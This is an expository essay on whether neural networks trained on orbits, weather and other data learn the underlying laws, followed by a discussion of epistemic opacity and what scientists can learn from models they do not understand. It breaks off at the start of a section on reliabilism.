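The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. Masses, distances and orbit shapes varied, and the planets did not attract one another. The researchers turned each system into a sequence of 1,000 positions, recorded either every week or every six months. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with 109 million weights to predict the next position in a sequence from all the earlier ones. For each coordinate, it chose among 7,000 narrow bins, much as a language model chooses among words.

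The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in solar systems it had not seen in training. One step ahead, their mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position, and a hundred steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe to find out what else the network had learned. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some patterns over others when it generalises from a few examples. The researchers fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on a small set of invented examples and then examine what it predicts for the remaining cases.

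The method is easiest to follow in another of their tests, in which a piece moves along a row of up to five squares. It starts on the first square and can go left, go right or stay, so the sequences "right, left" and "stay, stay" both end on the first square. The researchers give each square an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on some labelled sequences and have it label others. If the network tracks which square the piece is on, it should give the same label to all sequences that end on the same square. Over many random labellings, it should also often give different labels to sequences that end on different squares. The probe measures consistency rather than accuracy, because a square missing from the examples has no correct label.

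For planets, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities play the role of the square, since they determine all later motion in Newton's mechanics. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each based on a different simple function of these quantities, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. They compared the copies with a control model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar outputs for very different physical states and different outputs for nearly identical ones.

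They also fine-tuned the network to predict forces, using 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it got most of the others badly wrong. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 systems with one planet each. They then summarised its predictions by symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², so it falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. For five samples of predictions, the search returned five different wrong formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search on the control model's predictions found Newton's formula all five times.

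Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. This goes further than their evidence, because each sample was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. It is more likely that no short formula fits those predictions, and that the search returned a different poor fit each time. Either way, the network had failed to learn the true law in a form it could apply.

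Other tasks gave similar results. Transformers and other networks trained on 20 million games of Othello almost always chose a legal next move. But the probe found that they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, so they had learned about as much of the board as they needed to choose the next move. Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented. Most of the models' estimates of the remaining values were poor, though this test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

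The Othello results also contain evidence that such learning carries over. By the probe's two measures, the transformer trained on games tracked the board no better than one that started from random weights. Yet when both learned to identify which colour had more tiles, the one trained on games was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Across networks, better probe scores went with better results on new tasks, so the probe measures something useful, but a network with a poor score could still benefit a great deal from what it had learned.

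In the orbit experiment, the network accurately predicted orbits in unfamiliar solar systems, which the researchers had generated by the same method as the training data, but it failed when given a new task involving those systems. The researchers did not test its predictions of orbits under changed gravity or around much heavier stars, which would have been more relevant to the practical argument.

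### Whether the network had learned the law after all

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the fine-tuning destroyed knowledge the network already had. They trained a similar network on orbits and kept its weights fixed afterwards. Then they fitted a probe in the more usual sense, a small model that recovers a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Their probe could only multiply the activations by fixed numbers and add up the results, so it had little capacity to compute the physics itself.

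They tested it on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range. The force recovered by the probe had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A probe fitted to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so a good part of the accuracy came from the network's processing of those positions. After the network was fine-tuned as Vafa and colleagues had done, the correlation was 0.05. Internò and colleagues attribute the drop to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the mass of our sun. During fine-tuning, the activations lost information about speed and distance but kept information about mass.

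This is a plausible account of the failure in our own solar system. It explains the five wrong formulas less well, because those came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of different masses. The formula Internò and colleagues extracted contains Newton's 1/r² but also a leftover term, so even before fine-tuning, the network represented the law only approximately. A probe can also recover a quantity that the network does not use for its predictions. For someone who wants to adapt a trained network to a new purpose, it may not matter much whether the law was never there or disappeared during the adaptation.

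Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the original training instead. They suspected that the bins were the problem, because a network starts out treating neighbouring bins as unrelated, and Vafa and colleagues' network had never fully learned which bins lie next to each other. Liu and colleagues therefore used plain coordinates. They also added noise to the past positions during training, because otherwise small errors in the network's forecasts built up until the planet fell into the sun or flew off. The new network predicted orbits more accurately than the best version with bins. A probe could recover the quantities that describe Kepler's ellipse, such as its length and width, almost perfectly from the network's activations. But it could recover the force with the same precision only when Liu and colleagues gave the network at most the two latest positions.

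In Newton's mechanics, a planet's last two positions are enough to predict its next one. Suppose a planet has moved from 8 to 10 along some line during the last time step. If nothing pulled on it, it would reach 12 in the next. If it only reaches 11.5, the missing 0.5 is the effect of the force. To supply this correction, a network that is given only two positions must calculate something equivalent to the force. If it is given a hundred positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

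The network that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately than the one that calculated forces, because noise in a few positions affects a fitted ellipse less than it affects a calculated force. Liu and colleagues speculate that calculating forces would work better far outside the training data, but they did not test this. All their planets orbited a star of the same mass, so neither network could have learned how planets move around a heavier star.

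Other work suggests that what a network appears to learn depends heavily on how researchers train and test it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks form more compact internal models when they are also trained to predict their own next internal state. Ordinary training does not guarantee such compact models. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) finds that video models learn physical laws to varying degrees just from predicting pixels, and cautions that a model may have learned a law even if it generates a video that breaks it.

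Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tested whether building physical structure into a network improves its long forecasts. They showed networks two images of a swinging pendulum and had them forecast the next 20 seconds. One network repeatedly predicted features of the next image. Another learned how the pendulum's energy depends on its angle and calculated the motion from that, using built-in equations of mechanics. The typical error in the angle was about 50 degrees for the first network and 13 for the second. For a pendulum slowed by friction, the errors were about 65 degrees and under 3.

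Christou and colleagues also improved a network's forecasts of orbits by training it to output angular momentum, a quantity that stays constant as a planet goes round. But a network that output physical quantities more accurately did not always make better long-run forecasts. This matters to the dispute about Vafa and colleagues' network because finding the force in a network's activations is not enough to show that its forecasts will hold up. The network must also use that information to make the forecasts.

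### Heat and cold beyond the record

Weather forecasting provides a more practical test, because real conditions go beyond a learned model's training data and its forecasts can be compared with those of a physics-based model for the same days. The physics-based model's equations stay the same when the weather goes beyond the historical record, whereas the learned model has only a few decades of past weather to learn from. Learned models now match or beat the best physics-based ones on standard scores, which average over all kinds of weather, but whether they do as well on extremes is disputed.

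In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that the physics-based, high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The learned models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin over the previous record. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that such models cannot extrapolate.

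Van Velthoven and colleagues object that a model could show the same errors even if it extrapolated well. The three learned models each give a single forecast, and training on squared error pushes that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 41 °C and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 40. Researchers who look only at record-breaking days will find this forecast 2 degrees too low every time, although it is 2 degrees too high just as often on the other days. A fairer test uses an ensemble, a set of alternative forecasts like the 50 runs for Melissa. In this example, half the runs of a good ensemble would predict a record.

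They therefore compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022, for forecasts 2 to 10 days ahead. They started with the 1979–2021 record for each place and month as the threshold, then raised it in steps proportional to how much the yearly extremes usually vary there. If the record is 40 °C and the step is 1.5 degrees, the threshold rises to 41.5 °C and then to 43 °C. They scored every day, whether or not a record was broken, so that a model could not score well by always predicting records.

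The learned ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble for heat and cold records at almost every forecast range and threshold. For heat, their lead grew as the threshold rose, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted extreme records too often. For wind, their lead shrank with stronger records and longer forecasts. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reached the same conclusion about heat in all the regions they considered and confirmed it with weather-station measurements.

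Even for single forecasts, which model looks better depends on how the forecasts are scored. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that ECMWF's high-resolution model predicts records far more often than the learned models. It therefore looks better when researchers count only the days on which a record fell, and worse when they penalise false alarms more heavily than misses. Most of the difference comes from how readily each model predicts records, and the forecasts contain similar amounts of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds that GraphCast and FuXi do better in most settings, including at record levels. A heat-warning service that considers a missed heatwave worse than a false alarm might reasonably prefer the physics-based forecast as it stands, or it could use a learned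 model and issue warnings at a lower predicted temperature.

These results count heavily against Zhang and colleagues' conclusion, but the records were local. A temperature that has never occurred in Denmark in June may be common in Spain, and the learned models trained on data from both countries. They may have predicted the records well because their training data included similar weather from elsewhere.

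### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Researchers can test whether a model predicts extremes absent from its training data by removing every example of them before training. Sun and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, an earlier learned weather model, in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. Both versions forecast the world's weather about equally well. But the version trained without strong storms had not learned from weaker ones how far a storm can intensify, and it could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms.

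When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model kept some of its skill there, apparently by applying what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This fits the suspicion about local heat records. Hurricane Melissa's strength was also within the range of the training data, since Hurricane Dorian had reached the same 185 mph in 2019, one of the storm model's training years.

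Newer models have not been put through Sun and colleagues' test, but they have forecast many real storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, the network behind Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, forecast location better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared. Its lead on overall scores was larger around cyclones than for the world as a whole, which is the opposite of what we would expect if learned models were good only at ordinary weather.

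FGN's peak winds, however, were too weak, while those of the physics-based ensemble were more accurate. Part of the reason may be that FGN learned mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that understates the winds of cyclones. Google DeepMind later fine-tuned FGN on more recent ECMWF data with stronger winds, but its storms still resemble those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove that the training data caused the weak winds. The storm model that Papin consulted for Melissa had the advantage of also being trained on records of storms' actual strength.

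FGN reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure in storms, although its training scored each variable at each point separately and never rewarded the relationship itself. Stronger storms have lower pressure at the centre, and the rank correlation between wind and central pressure was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts and −0.88 in ECMWF's data. One referee of the storm model's paper had objected to point-by-point scores, and this result partly answers that objection.

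The claim that a predictor fails in new conditions unless it has learned the underlying law is therefore too strong. Learned models forecast record-breaking local heat and cold better than a physics-based model. A defender of the claim could reply that these models must have learned enough of the physics. That may be true, but the claim then can't be tested without another way to tell whether a network has learned a law, and researchers disagree about this even in the case of a single planet orbiting a star.

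The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a learned predictor is likely to fail in two situations. One is when its training data contain nothing similar anywhere, as with FourCastNet and strong storms. The other is when people use it to answer a different kind of question, as when the orbit network was used to predict force. Good scores on ordinary cases do not show whether a predictor will fail in either situation.

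### Theories outside their range

Scientists who have a theory can also go wrong in new conditions. *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026) describes Newton's mechanics as the form Einstein's mechanics takes at speeds well below that of light. The correction to Newton's formulas depends on the factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the speed of the object and c the speed of light. For the Earth, which moves at 30 km/s, this factor differs from 1 by 5 parts in a billion. At 90% of the speed of light it is about 2.3, and Newton's formulas for momentum and energy are badly wrong.

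We can say where Newton's theory stops working because we have Einstein's, which Le Verrier lacked in 1859. Having correctly predicted Neptune, he attributed the unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet. Astronomers looked for this planet, which they called Vulcan, for decades. Le Verrier could use Newton's theory to detect and measure the discrepancy and to propose a cause that others could check, but the theory also led him to the wrong cause. A person who understands a law can often detect a failure, but may not be able to correct it if the law itself is wrong.

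Someone without a theory can sometimes correct a failure too. If a learned model underestimates peak winds by a steady amount, a forecaster can add the difference without knowing why it arises. The correction will work only as long as the error stays the same, and a forecaster who knew the cause could better judge when it might change. To find the cause, she would need to know about the model and its training data as much as about storms.

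Physics-based weather models also rely partly on past data. Clouds and small eddies fit between the points of the models' grids, so modellers represent them with approximate rules, which they adjust to match past weather. These rules, too, may fail in a new climate.

Forecasting centres now run learned and physics-based models side by side. ECMWF began running its own learned ensemble regularly in 2025 and still runs its physics-based one. The US National Weather Service followed in December 2025 and also combines the two kinds of forecast in a single large ensemble. When the two differ, forecasters have a reason to look more closely. Google's engineers would have had a similar reason if they had kept comparing their flu estimates with the CDC's.

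The two kinds of model are not fully independent. Every forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere, which forecasting centres produce by combining observations with a physics-based model. WeatherNext 2 was trained on past estimates made in a similar way, and it starts from ECMWF's estimate, so it would lose its starting point if ECMWF switched off its physics-based system. If the estimate is wrong, for instance because few instruments cover the ocean where a storm is forming, the two forecasts can agree and both be wrong.

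## Why a machine can be fully recorded and still not understood

A computer can save every weight and activation behind a forecast, whereas nobody can record every cell of a working human brain. But a forecaster with the complete record still would not know why the storm model predicted a Category 5 storm. Part of the difficulty is the amount of data. Reading aloud the 87 million numbers for a single moment of the atmosphere would take her nearly three years at one per second without stopping, and she would still have to work out what the numbers were for.

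### Opacity and secrecy

The standard definition of opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). Under this definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. An element is relevant if it bears on whether the result deserves belief. A process can therefore be opaque to a nurse but not to an engineer, or to everyone this year but not next year.

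Humphreys also defined a stronger kind of opacity. A process is essentially opaque to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all the relevant elements. A simulation with billions of steps is essentially opaque to humans if every step counts as relevant, because nobody lives long enough to check them all. By that standard, physics-based weather forecasts are as opaque as learned ones. The two differ only if the relevant elements are a few larger steps. Meteorologists can name such steps in a physics-based model, but nobody has yet found most of them in the storm network. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. On this view, a forecaster who found that the Category 5 runs depended on warm water would have made the network a little less opaque to herself.

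A system can be opaque without being secret. Suppose a bank refuses loans to anyone whose debts exceed half their income, and keeps the rule secret. Applicants can't tell why they were refused, but the bank could explain it in one sentence. Google DeepMind published the storm model's weights, but we still don't understand how the model makes its predictions.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three things a person may know about a program. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm that the whole program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the machine and the data. A person can have any one of these without the other two.

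The storm model is functionally transparent only to a limited extent. Anyone can state the arithmetic of its layers, but face-recognition networks use the same arithmetic. Nobody can state the procedure by which these particular weights turn the state of the ocean and the air into a peak wind. The model's structure is also only partly transparent. Its engineers can point to the lines of code that carry out each layer, but they cannot point to the weights that deal with wind shear, or say whether any particular group of weights does. The run is the easiest part to make transparent. Engineers with the right logs could say which version produced the forecast of 25 October and which estimate of the atmosphere it started from. If a corrupted file had supplied the wrong ocean temperatures, these logs would reveal the error, but even a perfect understanding of the algorithm would not.

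### Knowing the training rule without understanding the training

The storm model's engineers also know exactly how training changed the weights. Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that this is not enough to understand how the network learned. They distinguish prediction opacity, which is not knowing what real-world patterns the trained network has encoded, from learning opacity, which is not understanding how the weights develop during training. The behaviour of the learning process still surprises designers, even though they have full access to it.

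One such surprise is grokking, in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time and then rather suddenly begins to do well on new ones. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. Nothing in the training rule, which is the same throughout, would lead an engineer to expect the sudden improvement.

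Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature. One is sensitivity to the starting point, as when a tiny push determines which side of a roof a ball on the ridge rolls down. Suppose a very small network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and has to learn to return the input unchanged, so the product of the weights must be 1. Training moves both weights to 1 if they start at 0.1, and to −1 if they start at −0.1. The two trained networks give identical answers with opposite weights, and someone who compared the weights might think the networks had learned different things.

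The other two properties are feedback, since every adjustment depends on the weights that earlier adjustments produced, and sensitivity to the training data. Engineers could not remove these properties without changing how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. Their conclusion is plausible for the exact path of the weights, but less so for coarser questions. Meteorologists cannot say months ahead where a particular hurricane will form, but they can explain why hurricanes form in late summer. Similarly, researchers did not have to follow each weight to find that a network's internal complexity typically falls when grokking occurs, which suggests that a compact rule is replacing a store of examples.

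### Neuroscientific methods applied to a computer chip

We may fail to understand a fully recorded system because it is too complicated or because our methods of analysis are inadequate. To test the methods, researchers need a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how the 6502's 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) were connected. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the original games.

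Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an animal. They could record every transistor and wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second. They then applied analyses that neuroscientists commonly use on brains.

They also knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn it. The processor reads an instruction from memory and decodes it. The instruction may be to add the contents of two registers, which are small stores of one byte each. The circuit that adds them is made of smaller circuits that each add one binary digit. These are made of logic gates, and the gates are made of transistors. The student can explain each level by the one below it and say what would go wrong if a part failed.

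One common way to study a brain is to see what an animal can no longer do after part of its brain is injured. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, by fixing each in its "on" state, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. It needed 1,560 transistors for all three games, 200 for exactly two and 186 for only one. Disabling any of the others made no difference. The transistors belong to circuits that do simple things such as addition, so it would be misleading for a neuroscientist to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", and we can infer little from the result about what they would do in a fourth game.

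Neuroscientists also measure a cell's tuning, which is how its activity varies with some feature of the outside world. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. The five shown in the paper had no direct part in setting that brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the transistors' activity differed between stages of the game, which also differed in brightness.

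The researchers then averaged the activity of whole regions of the chip, as some brain recordings do. They found rhythms that looked much like those of real brains but were by-products of the computation. To see which regions influenced which, they used Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another signal better than the second signal's own past does alone. A falling barometer would pass this test for storms, although it does not cause them. On the chip, the test correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. For *Pitfall*, it missed the accumulator's equally real effect on the registers.

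Finally, they looked for a few patterns that could together account for the activity of all the transistors. Of the six patterns they extracted, two followed the chip's clock and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and a neuroscientist has no such list for the brain. Even the wiring analysis was misleading in one way, because it sorted the transistors into several types by their connections, while the chip has only one physical type.

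None of the analyses revealed the levels that a student learns. This is good evidence that more data alone will not produce understanding, because no one could have had more data. It is weaker evidence about brains, which differ from processors in many ways, and it is not evidence against methods nobody tried. The experiment was also limited to three games that were just starting up. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more by making the chip repeat a single operation while they disabled its parts. They could also have searched for an adder if they had started from the hypothesis that the chip contains one. The analyses lacked an idea of what to look for. Engineers have that idea because other engineers designed the chip in separate parts with separate jobs, but nobody designed the inside of a trained network.

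### Whether a trained network has a short description

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that there may be no short explanation of how a trained network works. A programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand those lines. But after training, nobody can explain how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog except by pointing to its weights and the arithmetic.

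Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on whether a system can be described compactly. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go players have written instructional books for centuries, but each rule helps only a little, and no short list of rules captures how to play well. Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of any system that copes with a complicated world. People know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns carry them and that a famous song is about red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a system that knows them must store them. If understanding requires a compact description, and a network's competence consists largely of facts like these, then no one can fully understand how the trained network works.

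Attempts to shrink networks give some support to this. Lillicrap and Kording report that engineers could not readily compress a network for classifying photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that the compressed versions were no easier to understand. But this shows only what engineers had managed by 2019. The problem also differs from computational irreducibility, where the only way to find out what a process will do is to run it.

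Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how networks and brains learn instead of what they have learned, because the rules of learning are short. Stein and Raidl's work suggests that this may help less than it seems, since a short rule can produce a process that nobody understands.

Neuroscientists who hope for more than this often point to gases. A physicist cannot list the positions of all the molecules in a bottle, but she can predict a great deal about the gas from its temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the molecules of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They concede that a simplified account of, say, how the brain controls eye movements could be useful, but deny that any such account could perform the brain's tasks in a complicated environment.

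That seems correct, but a good deal of understanding is still possible. A description much too short to replace a system may still answer most of the questions that people ask about it. A bilingual dictionary cannot be reduced to a page, for example, but a page is enough to explain how it is organised, how to find a word and what happens if a sheet is missing. Some large networks also have simple descriptions. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an artificial network of 5,000 units whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers specify its state. That network is linear, which makes it far simpler than one that recognises photographs. Researchers have to look inside the more complicated networks to find out whether their organisation also fits on a page.

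### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Scientists usually care more about storms or diseases than about the models that predict them. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that scientists can learn about a phenomenon from a model they do not understand. She sees the main obstacle as link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the real process it is meant to represent.

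She begins with a model that anyone can understand completely. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know how neighbourhoods become segregated. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. With eight neighbours, a coin with two of its own kind (25%) moves, and one with three (37.5%) stays. After enough moves the board is segregated, although the rule requires only 30% of a coin's neighbours to be of its own kind. But the model shows only how segregation could arise. To learn whether real cities became segregated this way, researchers needed evidence about why people move, and they obtained some only years later. If discrimination by institutions had caused all real segregation, the model would have been just as easy to understand and would have explained none of it.

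Sullivan also points out that scientists constantly use programs with hidden parts. A climate modeller may need the factorial of 7, which is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A computer can calculate this in more than one way, and the modeller can explain the climate without knowing which way it uses. Sullivan accepts that a model would teach us little if we knew only its inputs and outputs, but she argues that we know more than that about neural networks. Researchers know how they trained the network and can find out roughly which parts of an input affected its answer.

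Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy, and its developers claim it does so better than dermatologists. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, and they use its appearance to decide when to take a biopsy. The link is therefore strong, at least for white skin, on which the developers mainly trained the network. She thinks such a network can help doctors understand why a particular mole needs attention.

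Deep Patient, a network trained on the hospital records of some 700,000 people, is an intermediate case. It predicts 78 conditions, including schizophrenia and severe diabetes, more accurately than earlier models, but it was unexpectedly poor at predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so knowing that a patient was tested does little to help predict the disease. If so, the network partly relied on doctors' decisions to order tests, which are not part of how a disease develops. Researchers can use the patterns it found to form hypotheses for clinical studies, but those patterns do not yet explain why people fall ill.

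The link is weakest for a network built to tell from dating-site photographs whether people were gay or straight. Given five pictures of each of two people, one gay and one straight, it correctly identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and poses, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth, so its accuracy gives little support to the theory.

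These cases show convincingly that accuracy is not enough and that outside evidence matters, but they do not show that opacity is harmless. Someone who gives three plants the same amount of water and different amounts of light may learn that light matters, but cannot conclude that water does not. To show that opacity makes no difference, Sullivan would have to compare models with equally good links and different degrees of opacity. Opacity also contributes to link uncertainty. If doctors could see what Deep Patient had learned, they could judge much more easily whether it depends on signs of disease or on their colleagues' habits.

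Justin (2024), in *Deep Learning in Science*, reviews another objection, by the philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, that Sullivan's argument works only for a very weak notion of understanding. Schelling's model shows one way segregation could come about. Deep Patient shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records, but this doesn't show how schizophrenia could come about. A doctor who knows that the prediction is possible has learned something about the records, but perhaps nothing about the disease.

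The philosopher Florian Boge gives a reason to think that neural networks are opaque in a more serious way than Sullivan's factorial program. In the equation for a mass bouncing on a spring, one symbol stands for friction, so a physicist can ask what would happen with less of it. The weights in a neural network do not come with any such meaning. Scientists know what the inputs and outputs stand for, but training produces everything in between. The climate modeller knows that her program computes factorials, even if she does not know how, whereas the builders of a network often do not know which quantities it computes on the way to its answer. Justin uses Boge's work to argue that networks are not harmless black boxes.

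Boge's main concern is that scientists could discover things they cannot explain. Astronomers who used a neural network to find four new pulsars could explain what they had found because they already had the concept of a pulsar. But suppose a network sorts signals into groups without being told what to look for, and one group matches nothing astronomers know. They would have good evidence of a new phenomenon but no concept with which to start explaining it. The mole classifier, by contrast, can add to doctors' understanding because they already understood most of what they needed, so it is a poor guide to cases where nobody has that understanding.

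Boge perhaps underrates what scientists can do with an unexplained pattern. Hempel's example of a prediction without an explanation was that electrical resistance rises with temperature, and this pattern at least gave scientists something specific to explain. A pattern found by a network could do the same if scientists can work out what it is. They may have to look at the network's activations to do so, and may be able to recover the meaning that the weights lack at the start.

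### A network trained on a theory

Meskhidze writes in *Beyond Classification and Prediction* that many researchers in astronomy still regard opacity as a major obstacle to using machine learning. She discusses the attempt to reduce this opacity by building physical laws into the learning program. In another case study, she argues that cosmologists can learn from a network that contains no physics.

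The cosmologists wanted to know basic quantities such as the density of matter in the universe. They can simulate how matter clumps together under gravity for any assumed values of these quantities, and compare the result with the observed distribution of galaxies. But a single simulation may follow more than 16 million particles, and the comparison requires results for a very large number of combinations of values. One group therefore ran only 37 simulations, spread over the possible values of five quantities, and trained a program to estimate the results in between. On ten test cases, its estimates of how strongly matter clumps at different scales were within 1% of the simulated ones. A second group used a neural network, which covered a wider range but needed roughly ten times as many simulations to train.

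These programs, called emulators, do not model gravity. Meskhidze argues that cosmologists who use them still understand why our universe looks as it does, because they understand the simulations that the emulators imitate. They know the physics and have chosen to ignore it for the moment. To explain why matter clumps at all, across a wide range of possible universes, they have to go back to the simulations.

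Meskhidze considers the emulators transparent in all three of Creel's senses, but she asks only that users know what kind of algorithm they are running. The storm model would also meet that standard. It is more accurate to say that the emulators' opacity does little harm. The link between the emulator and the simulation is not in doubt, because the cosmologists built it and can check any suspicious estimate by running the simulation. Doctors who use Deep Patient can't make such a check because they have no simulation of schizophrenia. Meskhidze accepts that the worry about black boxes may be justified in such cases.

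### Explanations after the fact

Many researchers try to get around opacity by explaining a network's answers after it gives them. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of a photograph that most affected the result. In a well-known case, this kind of analysis showed that a program for telling wolves from dogs was relying on snow in the background. An explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what the network relied on, as this one did.

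Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that an explanation of a model need not explain the phenomenon the model predicts, however accurate the model and however faithful the explanation. Tests of accuracy compare the model's predictions with what happens, and tests of faithfulness compare the explanation with the model. Neither checks whether the model reaches its answer in the way that nature produces the result.

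Suppose, for example, that a network predicts storms accurately from barometer readings. A faithful explanation of the network would show that it relies on those readings, but barometers do not cause storms. A more detailed account, down to the network's individual circuits, would not explain what causes storms, because it would only describe more precisely how the network uses the readings.

Oh and Jin do not measure how often explanations are faithful in practice, and their argument does not depend on it. A model that predicted perfectly in all conditions would arguably have to capture the causes. For example, a model that still predicted the weather correctly after someone had artificially lowered the barometer's reading could not be relying on the reading alone. But a held-out test rarely includes such cases, and scientists would have to know which interventions to try. This is the kind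 of outside evidence that Oh and Jin say is needed. Faithful explanations can still suggest what to test. If a saliency map shows that the mole classifier relies on a pattern at the edge of a mole that dermatologists have never considered, the dermatologists have a new hypothesis to examine under the microscope.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

People have learned new ideas from an opaque system. The chess program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero that human players did not seem to have. They showed positions illustrating these concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters, who became better at solving such positions.

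The grandmasters learned particular ideas from AlphaZero that they could then use themselves, which is some evidence of understanding and not just of trust in a strong program. They did not have to understand AlphaZero as a whole, and could not have. This also counts against the most pessimistic reading of Lillicrap and Kording, because parts of what AlphaZero does can be described briefly enough to teach, even if no short description captures all of it. But the study involved only four people, all exceptionally good at chess, and it measured improvement on positions chosen to illustrate the concepts. It does not show how much of AlphaZero's strength people could learn, or whether the grandmasters won more games.

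Chess also avoids the problem of link uncertainty almost entirely. AlphaZero plays the same game as the grandmasters, under rules that everyone knows, so a concept that helps it win is a concept about chess. A player who doubts a new idea can quickly test it in a game. A biologist who extracted an equally clear concept from a network trained on patients' records would first have to find out whether it described the disease, the patients or how the hospital keeps records.

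## Relying on a system's record instead of its workings

A doctor who cannot find out what a network has learned about a disease can still check how often its predictions are correct. People rely on many things in this way. For example, they trusted their eyes long before anyone knew what a retina does. In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended relying on opaque programs for the same reason, and called their view computational reliabilism. If they are right, scientists need good evidence that a program works before they rely on it, but they don't need to know how it works.

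### The argument from reliability

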